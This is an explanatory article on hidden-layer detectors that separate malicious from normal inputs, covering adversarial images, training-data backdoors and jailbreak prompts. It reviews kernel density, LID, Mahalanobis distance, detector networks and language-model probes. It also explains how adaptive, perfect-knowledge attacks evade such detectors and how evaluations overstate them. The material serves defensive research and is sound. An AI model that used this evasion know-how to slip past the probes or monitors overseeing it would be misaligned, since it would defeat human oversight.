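# Separating malicious from normal inputs in the hidden layers of neural networks

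## What does it mean for malicious and normal inputs to be separable?

Attackers can manipulate a neural network through the data it processes. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier misidentify an object, altering training examples can give a model a behaviour that appears later, and a cleverly worded prompt can get a language model to comply with a request it normally refuses. Some defences leave the network unchanged and add a detector, which scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors calculate this score from the numbers the network computes between input and output, assuming that malicious inputs produce different numbers than normal ones.

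*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten early detectors for image classifiers, several of which used the inner layers, and found a way to evade every one. Google DeepMind nevertheless uses detectors of this general type in user-facing versions of its language model Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). People disagree about whether such methods work partly because calling inputs "separable" can mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

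### Hidden features

A simple network is a chain of layers. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, layer $i$ computes

$$F^i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^i \cdot F^{i-1}(x) + b^i)$$

where $x$ is the input, training sets the numbers in the matrix $A^i$ and the vector $b^i$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer turns the vector it receives into a new one, and the final layer produces ten class scores, which a last step converts into probabilities. The vectors in between are the hidden features, or activations, of that photograph. The penultimate layer is the last hidden one, and the final linear layer computes the class scores directly from its features.

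A language model computes a separate feature vector at each layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A prompt of 200 tokens in a model with 30 layers yields 6,000 vectors, and anyone building a detector has to choose among them or combine them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen hidden features of a model. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe scores every token at one layer near the middle of the model and averages the scores. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) by default append a short instruction after the user's text and use only the vector for the instruction's last token, about two thirds of the way through the layers.

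Separability is the degree to which a given rule, applied at a given place in the network, can distinguish one set of inputs from another. It therefore depends on the rule, the place and the inputs as well as on the network.

### Malicious is not the same as unusual

An adversarial example starts from a normal input that the network classifies correctly. The attacker makes a small change, as measured by some distance, that alters the network's answer. When the input is an image, the two versions usually look the same to a person.

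In a backdoor attack, the attacker slips poisoned examples into the training data, each carrying a chosen trigger, and the network learns to respond to that trigger in the way the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a vision model output the attacker's label. A defender can look for the poisoned examples in the training set or for triggered inputs once the model is in use. In both cases, the poisoned examples have already helped shape any features taken from the finished model, a complication that does not arise with adversarial examples.

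For language models, malicious inputs also include harmful prompts, which ask outright for something the model should not supply, and jailbreaks, which are written to get around the model's refusal. These prompts are malicious because of what they ask for, and they need not be slightly altered versions of normal inputs.

A malicious input need not be unusual. The technical term for an unusual input is *out-of-distribution*, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) applies to inputs whose labels or feature values fall outside the training set. A photograph of a giraffe is out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no giraffe class, so a detector of unusual inputs can flag it even though nobody made it to cause an error. Such a detector can also miss a harmful prompt, which may be written in ordinary English. Kramár and colleagues chose to work on cyberattacks partly because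 harmful requests in that field closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems.

It can be hard even to tell whether an input is unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that detectors built on hidden features test whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data. This doesn't always match whether the input came from a different source.

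### Four claims that share a name

Suppose a detector uses only one hidden feature, and that feature's values for normal inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

The weakest claim is that a trained classifier can separate two known sets, one normal and one malicious. Suppose all the attacks in the collection have values between 50 and 51. A classifier trained on both sets learns to flag anything in that range. It catches every attack and wrongly flags only 1% of the normal inputs, which looks like an excellent result.

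Attacks can be separable from normal inputs without being improbable under a model of normal data alone. Low probability would be more useful to the defender, who could then detect attacks without having any examples of them. But in the example, normal inputs are as common between 50 and 51, where the attacks lie, as anywhere else, so even a perfect model of normal data assigns the attacks the same density as every normal input. The defender would need to know where the attacks are to treat that slice as suspicious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* lists this among the basic failures of feature-based methods, because the best measure of distance depends on the abnormal data, which the designer does not have.

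Carlini and Wagner ran one strong attack on CIFAR-10 against two detectors. A classifier trained on hidden features from early in the network caught 81% of the adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 28% of normal images, which is poor but well above chance. A density model of normal features at the penultimate layer did worse than chance, scoring the adversarial image as *more* normal than the photograph it came from 80% of the time. The two detectors used different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the detection rule.

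*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) gives a further reason for caution: density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a feature seldom falls between 90 and 100 for normal inputs, but does for attacks. If we rescale the feature so that this range shrinks to a hundredth of its length, every input can still be identified, but the density in that range rises a hundredfold, and the attacks may no longer look rare.

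The next claim is that the separation holds on attacks and data not used in fitting. Suppose all known attacks have a feature value of 120, and no normal input does. A model of normal data flags these attacks, but it would miss a new attack with a value of 70, within the normal range. It would also flag harmless inputs if the service gained new users whose inputs had values around 120. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general where the normal and abnormal distributions overlap, and suggests that practical methods may do well because they encounter "average-case" samples.

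Classifiers trained on both malicious and normal inputs have the same problem. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) identified malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same pattern in detectors that use records of an AI agent's tool calls instead of hidden features. A detector based on the text of those records was nearly perfect when trained and tested on different tasks within one benchmark, but the same design did no better than chance when trained on another benchmark. To test for this problem, David and Fomin train on all but one of their 13 datasets, test on the one left out, and repeat. This is a much harder test than a random split of a single dataset,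 though the held-out set is still one that somebody has already collected.

The strongest claim is that the separation holds even for the worst input an attacker can find. If every attack program in circulation produced feature values above 110 on every dataset, a threshold at 105 would catch all their attacks, including future ones. But some other alteration of the input might fool the network and give a value of 60. Existing programs never produce it because they were not written to look for it. An attacker who does look may find it quickly, and averaging results over past attacks would not have revealed the weakness.

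Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, states the worst-case claim exactly. Let $f$ be a classifier that may also reject an input, written $\bot$. Let $x$ be a normal input with correct label $y$, and $\hat{x}$ any version of it within distance $\epsilon$. The quantity to keep small is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right]$$

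An input counts as a failure if the system mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if any altered version within the allowed distance gets a wrong label and is not rejected. Counting rejected clean inputs as failures prevents a detector from scoring well by rejecting everything. The formula takes the maximum over altered versions, whereas an ordinary error rate would average over those in the test set. Prompts have no agreed distance for the formula, so for jailbreaks "worst case" in practice tends to mean the worst that a particular search has found.

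The four claims are not strictly ordered by strength. A probe trained on attacks may detect new ones even where a model fitted only to normal data fails. But evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, and a high score on a test set that resembles the training data supports only the weakest claim.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

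Suppose a detector scores three malicious inputs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four normal inputs at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.75 catches two of the three malicious inputs with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four normal inputs. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random normal one. In this example, the malicious input scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

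AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, and misleading for the same reason. Consider two detectors:

| | How the scores fall | AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% of attacks score above every normal input, the other 10% below every normal input | 0.90 | 90% |
| Detector B | 10% of normal inputs score above every attack, the other 90% below every attack | 0.90 | 0% |

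Anyone who can tolerate only a few false alarms would find detector A valuable and detector B worthless. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the area only over the range of false positive rates that a user could tolerate. The two kinds of measure can give different results in real experiments. When David and Fomin asked for a classification as "malicious" or "benign" in their appended instruction, the probe ranked inputs no better than when they asked for a meaningless "A" or "B". The meaningful labels did improve detection at a 1% false positive rate, although David and Fomin describe that measurement as noisy.

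A false positive rate of even 1% can be far too high when malicious inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and malicious inputs, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

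The share of flags that are right is the precision. If a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs is malicious, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. Raising the detection rate in the example from 95% to 100% leaves precision just under 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, the service would need a false positive rate of roughly one in 10,500.

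The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of break-ins. If a detector caught all of these and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that at that rate the security officer would have stopped paying attention.

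Current evaluations still tend to hide the problem. Abbasi and colleagues found that in eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of sessions, it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision also varied with the kind of normal input, from 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were plainly harmless to 3.9% when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

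A detector with low precision can still be useful if a flag only leads to a closer look. In the worked example, a second check that uses more compute would have to examine about 1% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues built a system like this, in which a probe that needs little compute classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. If a flag blocks the user instead, the 9,999 false alarms in the worked example are a serious problem.

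### What the attacker knows

All these rates depend on which attacks are in the test. A non-adaptive attack takes no account of the detector, while an adaptive attack is one that its author designs with knowledge of the detector, to succeed without raising a flag. Carlini and Wagner divide attackers more finely, into three levels:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attack works | Type |
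|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | Fools the classifier alone | Non-adaptive |
| Limited-knowledge | The detection method and how the defender trained it, but not the finished detector or its exact training data | Trains a substitute, defeats that, and relies on the result carrying over | Adaptive |
| Perfect-knowledge | Everything, including the detector's internal numbers | Searches for an input that fools classifier and detector together | Adaptive |

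Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks slightly differently, as white-box, gray-box or black-box, depending on whether the attacker has full, partial or minimal knowledge of the system. They count adaptive attacks as white-box. Carlini and Wagner call their limited-knowledge test a black-box attack, but it is gray-box under the later taxonomy because the attacker knows a good deal.

A non-adaptive attack, one designed without knowledge of the detector, can still be strong. The hidden-layer classifier caught 99% of attacks made with two simpler methods, but only 81% of those made with a non-adaptive method that was better at finding adversarial examples, and it had a 28% false positive rate. A detector that fails against a non-adaptive attack will also fail against attacks that use knowledge of it, so Carlini and Wagner try the non-adaptive attack first. They then try the perfect-knowledge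 attack and, if that succeeds, the limited-knowledge one.

Only adaptive attacks seriously test the worst-case claim. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one detector that worked directly on the images recognised 98% of fresh zero-knowledge attacks, but a perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time. A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret. The attacker has to express the goal of fooling both the classifier and the detector as a quantity that a computer can minimise step by step, and Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of quantity often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

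## How do detectors turn hidden features into an anomaly score?

A layer's output for one image can contain hundreds of numbers, which a detector has to reduce to a single score before anyone can set a threshold. In 2017 and 2018, researchers published four influential methods for doing this in image classifiers. Kernel density measures how close an input's features lie to those of training examples. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class, relative to how much the classes normally vary. The fourth method trains a second network to recognise attacks from the features.

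The attacks in the original comparisons described below were non-adaptive, and several of these detectors later failed against adaptive ones.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that natural images fill only a thin, curved region, called a manifold, in the space of all possible images. An attacker's small change should push an image off the manifold instead of along it, because a picture of a truck still shows a truck after the change. Feinman and colleagues look for this displacement in the last hidden layer, where they expect each class to occupy a simpler region than in the space of raw pixels.

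Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$ in that layer, let $t$ be the class that the network predicts, and let $X_t$ be the training examples of that class. The score is

$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training example contributes a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if its features nearly match those of $x$ and close to 0 if they are far away. The detector flags $x$ when the average of these numbers is low. The predicted class $t$ is wrong for a successful adversarial example, so the detector in effect checks whether an image classified as "truck" has features like those of real trucks.

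Suppose there are only two training examples, at distances 1 and 2 from the input, and $\sigma=1$. They contribute $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ and $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$, so the score is about 0.19. If the input moves to distances 2 and 3, the score drops to about 0.009. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without its minus sign, which must be a slip, because the examples at distances 1 and 2 would then contribute 2.7 and 54.6, and the most distant inputs would look the most normal.

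The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far each training example's influence reaches. If it is too small, the density has a spike at each training example and gaps in between. If it is too large, the spikes blur together and the score is nearly the same everywhere.

Feinman and colleagues tracked this score for a few handwritten digits as the basic iterative method altered them. The method takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the network's answer changed. An adversarial example therefore moves towards the training examples of the wrong class, and kernel density detects it only if it stops well short of them.

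Feinman and colleagues added a second score for inputs that lie too close to a boundary between classes. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off units of a network at random. They left dropout on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the output varied. Outputs tend to be less stable for images near a boundary. The two scores miss different inputs. When the basic iterative method pushed CIFAR-10 images far past the boundary, only 4% of the adversarial images had a higher dropout uncertainty than their originals, but 98.8% had a lower density.

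Feinman and colleagues combined the two with logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. With all their attacks pooled, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The inputs that the detector was not supposed to flag included images with random noise about as large as the attackers' changes. This is a useful control, because a detector that responded to any disturbance would have done badly.

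Experiments disagree on whether attacked images have a lower density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues found a lower density for 92% of CIFAR-10 images altered with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes few pixels. Carlini and Wagner's own test, described above, found a higher density 80% of the time, using a version that keeps the overall change small. The networks also differed. Feinman and colleagues attacked a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner attacked one with 91.5% accuracy. Either difference might explain the opposite results, but neither paper tests them separately.

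### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have the same density around them but differently arranged neighbours. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbours nearby, the same average distance to their nearest neighbours and the same kernel density. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

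LID measures how fast the neighbourhood fills up as it expands. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it gives four times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times as many. We can reverse this reasoning and work out the dimension from the growth. If a ball grows from radius $r_1$ to $r_2$ and its volume from $V_1$ to $V_2$, then

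$$m=\frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

With real data we count neighbours instead of measuring volume, and the answer need not be a whole number. Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ now be the distances from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in order, so that $r_k$ is the largest. Ma and colleagues use the estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

For distances 1, 2 and 4, the three logarithms are $\ln(1/4)\approx-1.386$, $\ln(2/4)\approx-0.693$ and $\ln(4/4)=0$. Their mean is about $-0.693$, so the estimate is $1/0.693\approx 1.44$. For distances 3, 3.5 and 4, the estimate is about 7.1. Neighbours crowded near the outer edge indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Distances of 10, 20 and 40 give 1.44 again, since only the ratios matter. Kernel density would fall sharply in that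 case because it depends on the distances themselves.

Ma and colleagues expect an adversarial example to have a high LID because it lies off the manifold of its own class. Its neighbours then come from several manifolds, which together span more directions than any one of them.

To turn the estimate into a detector, Ma and colleagues draw a random batch of 100 normal training examples and find each input's nearest neighbours within it (20 for CIFAR-10). They repeat this at every layer to get one LID estimate per layer, then train a logistic regression on these estimates from normal, noisy and adversarial images. With 20 neighbours, a fifth of the batch counts as "near", so each estimate is crude. They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples and argue that the trained classifier compensates. Batches of 1,000 improved detection further.

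On CIFAR-10, the LID detector had an AUROC of 0.989 against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, compared with 0.938 for kernel density and dropout uncertainty combined. It was also easier to tune, because its performance was less sensitive to $k$ than kernel density's was to the bandwidth. The best bandwidth ranged from 0.26 on CIFAR-10 to 3.79 on MNIST.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID, as used above, start from ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike. But some combinations of hidden features vary widely among normal images of a class while others hardly vary, and a deviation of the same size is more surprising in a combination that hardly varies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, account for this by fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class.

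They first average the features of the $N_c$ training examples in each class $c$. They then compute one covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together, pooled over all $N$ training examples:

$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

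The squared Mahalanobis distance from class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(x)=(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

and the anomaly score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score, which ranks inputs the same way in reverse.

Take a network with two hidden features and two classes, whose means are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Let the covariance be

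$$\hat\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

so that the features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. Consider two inputs that both lie near the class at $(4,0)$:

| Features of the input | Ordinary distance from (4,0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance from (4,0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.1) | 1.005 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| (3.8, 1) | 1.02 | 25.04 | 39.44 |

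The input at $(5,0.1)$ differs from the class mean by 1 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second, so its score is $1^2/1+0.1^2/0.04=1.25$. The input at $(3.8,1)$ differs by $-0.2$ and 1, so its score is $0.04+25=25.04$. The second input is only slightly farther from the mean in ordinary distance, but its second feature is five standard deviations from the mean because normal inputs barely vary in that feature. A threshold of 10 would flag only the second input.

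Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its connection to softmax, the step that converts class scores into probabilities. If each class really had a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and a share $\beta_c$ of all inputs belonged to class $c$, the probability of class $c$ given the features would be proportional to $\beta_c\exp(-d_c^2/2)$. Writing out the distance gives

$$d_c^2=\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi-2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

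The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare classes. The remaining terms are exactly those of a softmax classifier whose weights for class $c$ are $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}$ and whose constant term is $-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\ln\beta_c$.

The detector is useful because Mahalanobis distance keeps the term that cancels out of the class probabilities, and that term carries information about how typical an input is. In the example, with equally common classes, the class at $(4,0)$ gets the score $4\phi_1-8$, where $\phi_1$ is the first feature, and the other class gets 0. The second feature therefore has no effect on the classification. The classifier assigns both inputs to the class at $(4,0)$ with more than 99.9% probability, even though one of them is very atypical of that class.

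The argument does not prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, because distributions other than Gaussian classes with a shared covariance also lead to a softmax classifier. As evidence for the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues report that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own softmax. More recently, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), a study of out-of-distribution image detection, found that the assumption fits many networks poorly. Feature vectors vary in length far more than it allows, and detection performance differs greatly between networks. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models.

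Lee and colleagues also made two additions to the basic score. They alter each input slightly to move it towards its nearest class and then measure the distance again, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. They also compute a score at several layers and combine the scores with logistic regression. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers from SVHN, the basic score caught 54.5% of the SVHN images at a 5% false positive rate. Altering the input alone raised this to 92.3%, using several layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. Those images were unusual rather than malicious, but Lee and colleagues also used both additions against adversarial examples, so their main results do not measure Mahalanobis distance alone.

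### A second network as the detector

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attach a small network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers and train it to output the probability that the input is adversarial. They do not specify in advance what is abnormal about an attack.

They first train the classifier as usual (a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10) and freeze it. They then generate an adversarial version of each training image, which gives equal numbers of normal and adversarial examples, and train the small network to tell the two apart. The small network receives the whole grid of features at its layer, so it can use spatial patterns that a single distance would miss.

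Metzen and colleagues measured their detector's accuracy on a half-adversarial test set, so guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that reduced it below 10%. People could not see the attacks' changes to the images at any setting tested.

Training such a detector can be difficult, so a poor result doesn't show that malicious and normal inputs are inseparable. On larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a big collection of labelled images, accuracy was at least 85% except against small changes from one iterative attack, where the detector did no better than chance. But a detector trained on larger changes from the same attack recognised the small ones with 78% accuracy, so the hidden features did contain a usable difference that the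 earlier training had failed to find. Carlini and Wagner also found the training very sensitive to its settings when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 detector.

### Which methods need examples of attacks?

Feinman and colleagues object that a detector network trains on a sample of attacks, and nobody knows how much of the full range that sample covers. The objection applies to their own combined detector too, because its logistic regression also trains on adversarial images. The core of each distance-based score needs only normal data, but the published detectors use attacks to put the pieces together:

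| Method | What the normal examples provide | What the adversarial examples provide |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | The training features of each class | The weights for combining density with uncertainty |
| LID | The batch in which to look for neighbours | The weights of the layers and the choice of $k$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | The class means and the covariance | The weights of the layers and the size of the change to the input |
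| Detector network | Half of the training set | The other half |

A defender who has no examples of attacks could still use kernel density, LID or Mahalanobis distance at one layer and set the threshold to flag, say, 1% of normal inputs. The results for combined detectors do not show how well this would work. To detect out-of-distribution images, Lee and colleagues tried tuning their detector on adversarial examples instead of samples of those images. Detection usually remained good but sometimes dropped sharply. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, the detector caught 41.9% of SVHN images at a 5% false positive rate, down from 91.9%.

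### Comparing the scores on the same attacks

Lee and colleagues tested kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance on four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as straight lines and moves the image across the nearest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses numerical optimisation to find a small change that produces a wrong answer.

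In one paper, each detector's logistic regression was fit on 10% of the test images and evaluated on the rest. For a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against Carlini-Wagner examples was 0.559 for kernel density with predictive uncertainty, 0.822 for LID and 0.958 for Mahalanobis distance. The paper's introduction presents nearly the same figures for LID and Mahalanobis distance as detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, but the results section gives them as AUROCs.

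Mahalanobis distance was clearly best here, though the comparison was not quite even. For the uncertainty part of the first detector, Lee and colleagues used the probability of the network's top class instead of the dropout measure Feinman and colleagues proposed. The Mahalanobis detector also benefited from the altered inputs and from scores from several layers. LID also used several layers, but kernel density did not.

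The results also depend heavily on the network and on how each attack is run. In Ma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the LID detector had an AUROC of 0.989 against the Carlini-Wagner optimisation attack but only 0.824 against FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Lee and colleagues found the reverse on their ResNet, with 0.822 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.997 against FGSM. Their FGSM examples were unusually easy to detect, with a maximum pixel change that averaged about three times that of the Carlini-Wagner examples. The FGSM examples also fooled the classifier less often, and it still classified 24% of them correctly. Ma and colleagues ran their attacks at default settings and warn that these may not be the strongest versions.

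### When the attack is not the one used for tuning

A defender can seldom choose the attack, so Lee and colleagues also fitted each detector on FGSM examples alone and then tested it on the other attacks. These are the AUROCs for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Fitted on | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | The same attack | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
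| Kernel density with uncertainty | FGSM only | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| LID | The same attack | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| LID | FGSM only | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | The same attack | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell only slightly against two of the attacks, but by more than 0.13 against DeepFool. It was also not the best detector in every test. On a ResNet trained on SVHN, with the detectors fitted on FGSM, kernel density with uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.843 against DeepFool, compared with 0.722 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.673 for LID.

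The AUROC of 0.162 in the table is far below 0.5, which means that the detector distinguishes the two groups but ranks them the wrong way round. On DenseNet, another image classifier, the same detector went from 0.968 to 0.031, an almost perfect separation in reverse. Ma and colleagues saw the same reversal with a detector that used dropout uncertainty. After training on a one-step attack, it had an AUROC of 0.027 against a long run of the basic iterative method. They suggest that the iterative attack pushes images far beyond the class boundary, where the network's output is even more stable than for normal images. A classifier trained to treat *high* uncertainty as the sign of an attack then rates these images as the least likely to be attacks. Lee and colleagues used a different measure of uncertainty, but the same explanation probably applies.

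The accuracy of detector networks similarly depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on the iterative attack also worked against the weaker one-step attack, but not the other way round. Detectors also transferred better from small changes to larger ones of the same kind than from larger to smaller. On the ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on the one-step attack had 89% accuracy on that attack but only 61% on one version of DeepFool. Another detector, trained on a different version of DeepFool, was at least 81% accurate on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, the detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well.

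### The same scores on newer networks

The older scores are still used as benchmarks. For example, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method for adversarial images with LID and Lee and colleagues' version of Mahalanobis distance. But many current systems use newer models like CLIP, which is trained on pairs of images and captions and maps both into one shared feature space. Such a model need not have a fixed list of classes, so scores developed for ten-class classifiers may not work on it.

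These scores often work extremely well against non-adaptive attacks. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours. On a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder, every score had an AUROC of at least 0.966 on five image datasets, and many reached 1.000. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset for that model, nearest-neighbour distance did best and Mahalanobis distance did worst.

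The results were less uniform on ALBEF, a model that processes images and text separately and then merges them in a further encoder. One attack targeted the image features, and another targeted the merged features:

| Score on ALBEF | Attack on image features, ImageNet | Attack on merged features, ImageNet | Attack on merged features, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.814 | 1.000 |
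| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.986 | 0.519 | 0.993 |
| Kernel density | 0.968 | 0.668 | 0.992 |
| LID | 0.919 | 0.788 | 1.000 |

On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance detected one attack almost perfectly but was almost useless against another. Mahalanobis distance was the most robust, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the attacks on merged features would also have flagged 65% of the normal images. One likely reason is that all the scores except LID used only the image encoder's output. An attack on the image features changes that output directly, whereas an attack on the merged features can succeed while changing it less. This cannot be the whole explanation, since attacks on merged features were easy to detect on CIFAR-10.

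Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, report much lower figures for the same four scores on another CLIP model. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over three attacks was 0.693 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.692 for nearest-neighbour distance, 0.689 for kernel density and 0.656 for LID. These attacks took each detector into account, so the figures don't contradict the near-perfect ones from *GeoDetect*. Mahalanobis distance had a large advantage over kernel density in 2018, but here the two are nearly equal on CIFAR-10, and kernel density scored 0.02 higher on STL-10.

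The paper's own detector compares an image with many general text descriptions, summarises the pattern of matches in 43 numbers and passes these to a small trained network. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.793 under the same conditions. It took about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics chip, compared with about 6 for nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance. Running the CLIP model takes up nearly all of those 6 milliseconds, so a defender who already runs it can compute the simpler scores in almost no extra time.

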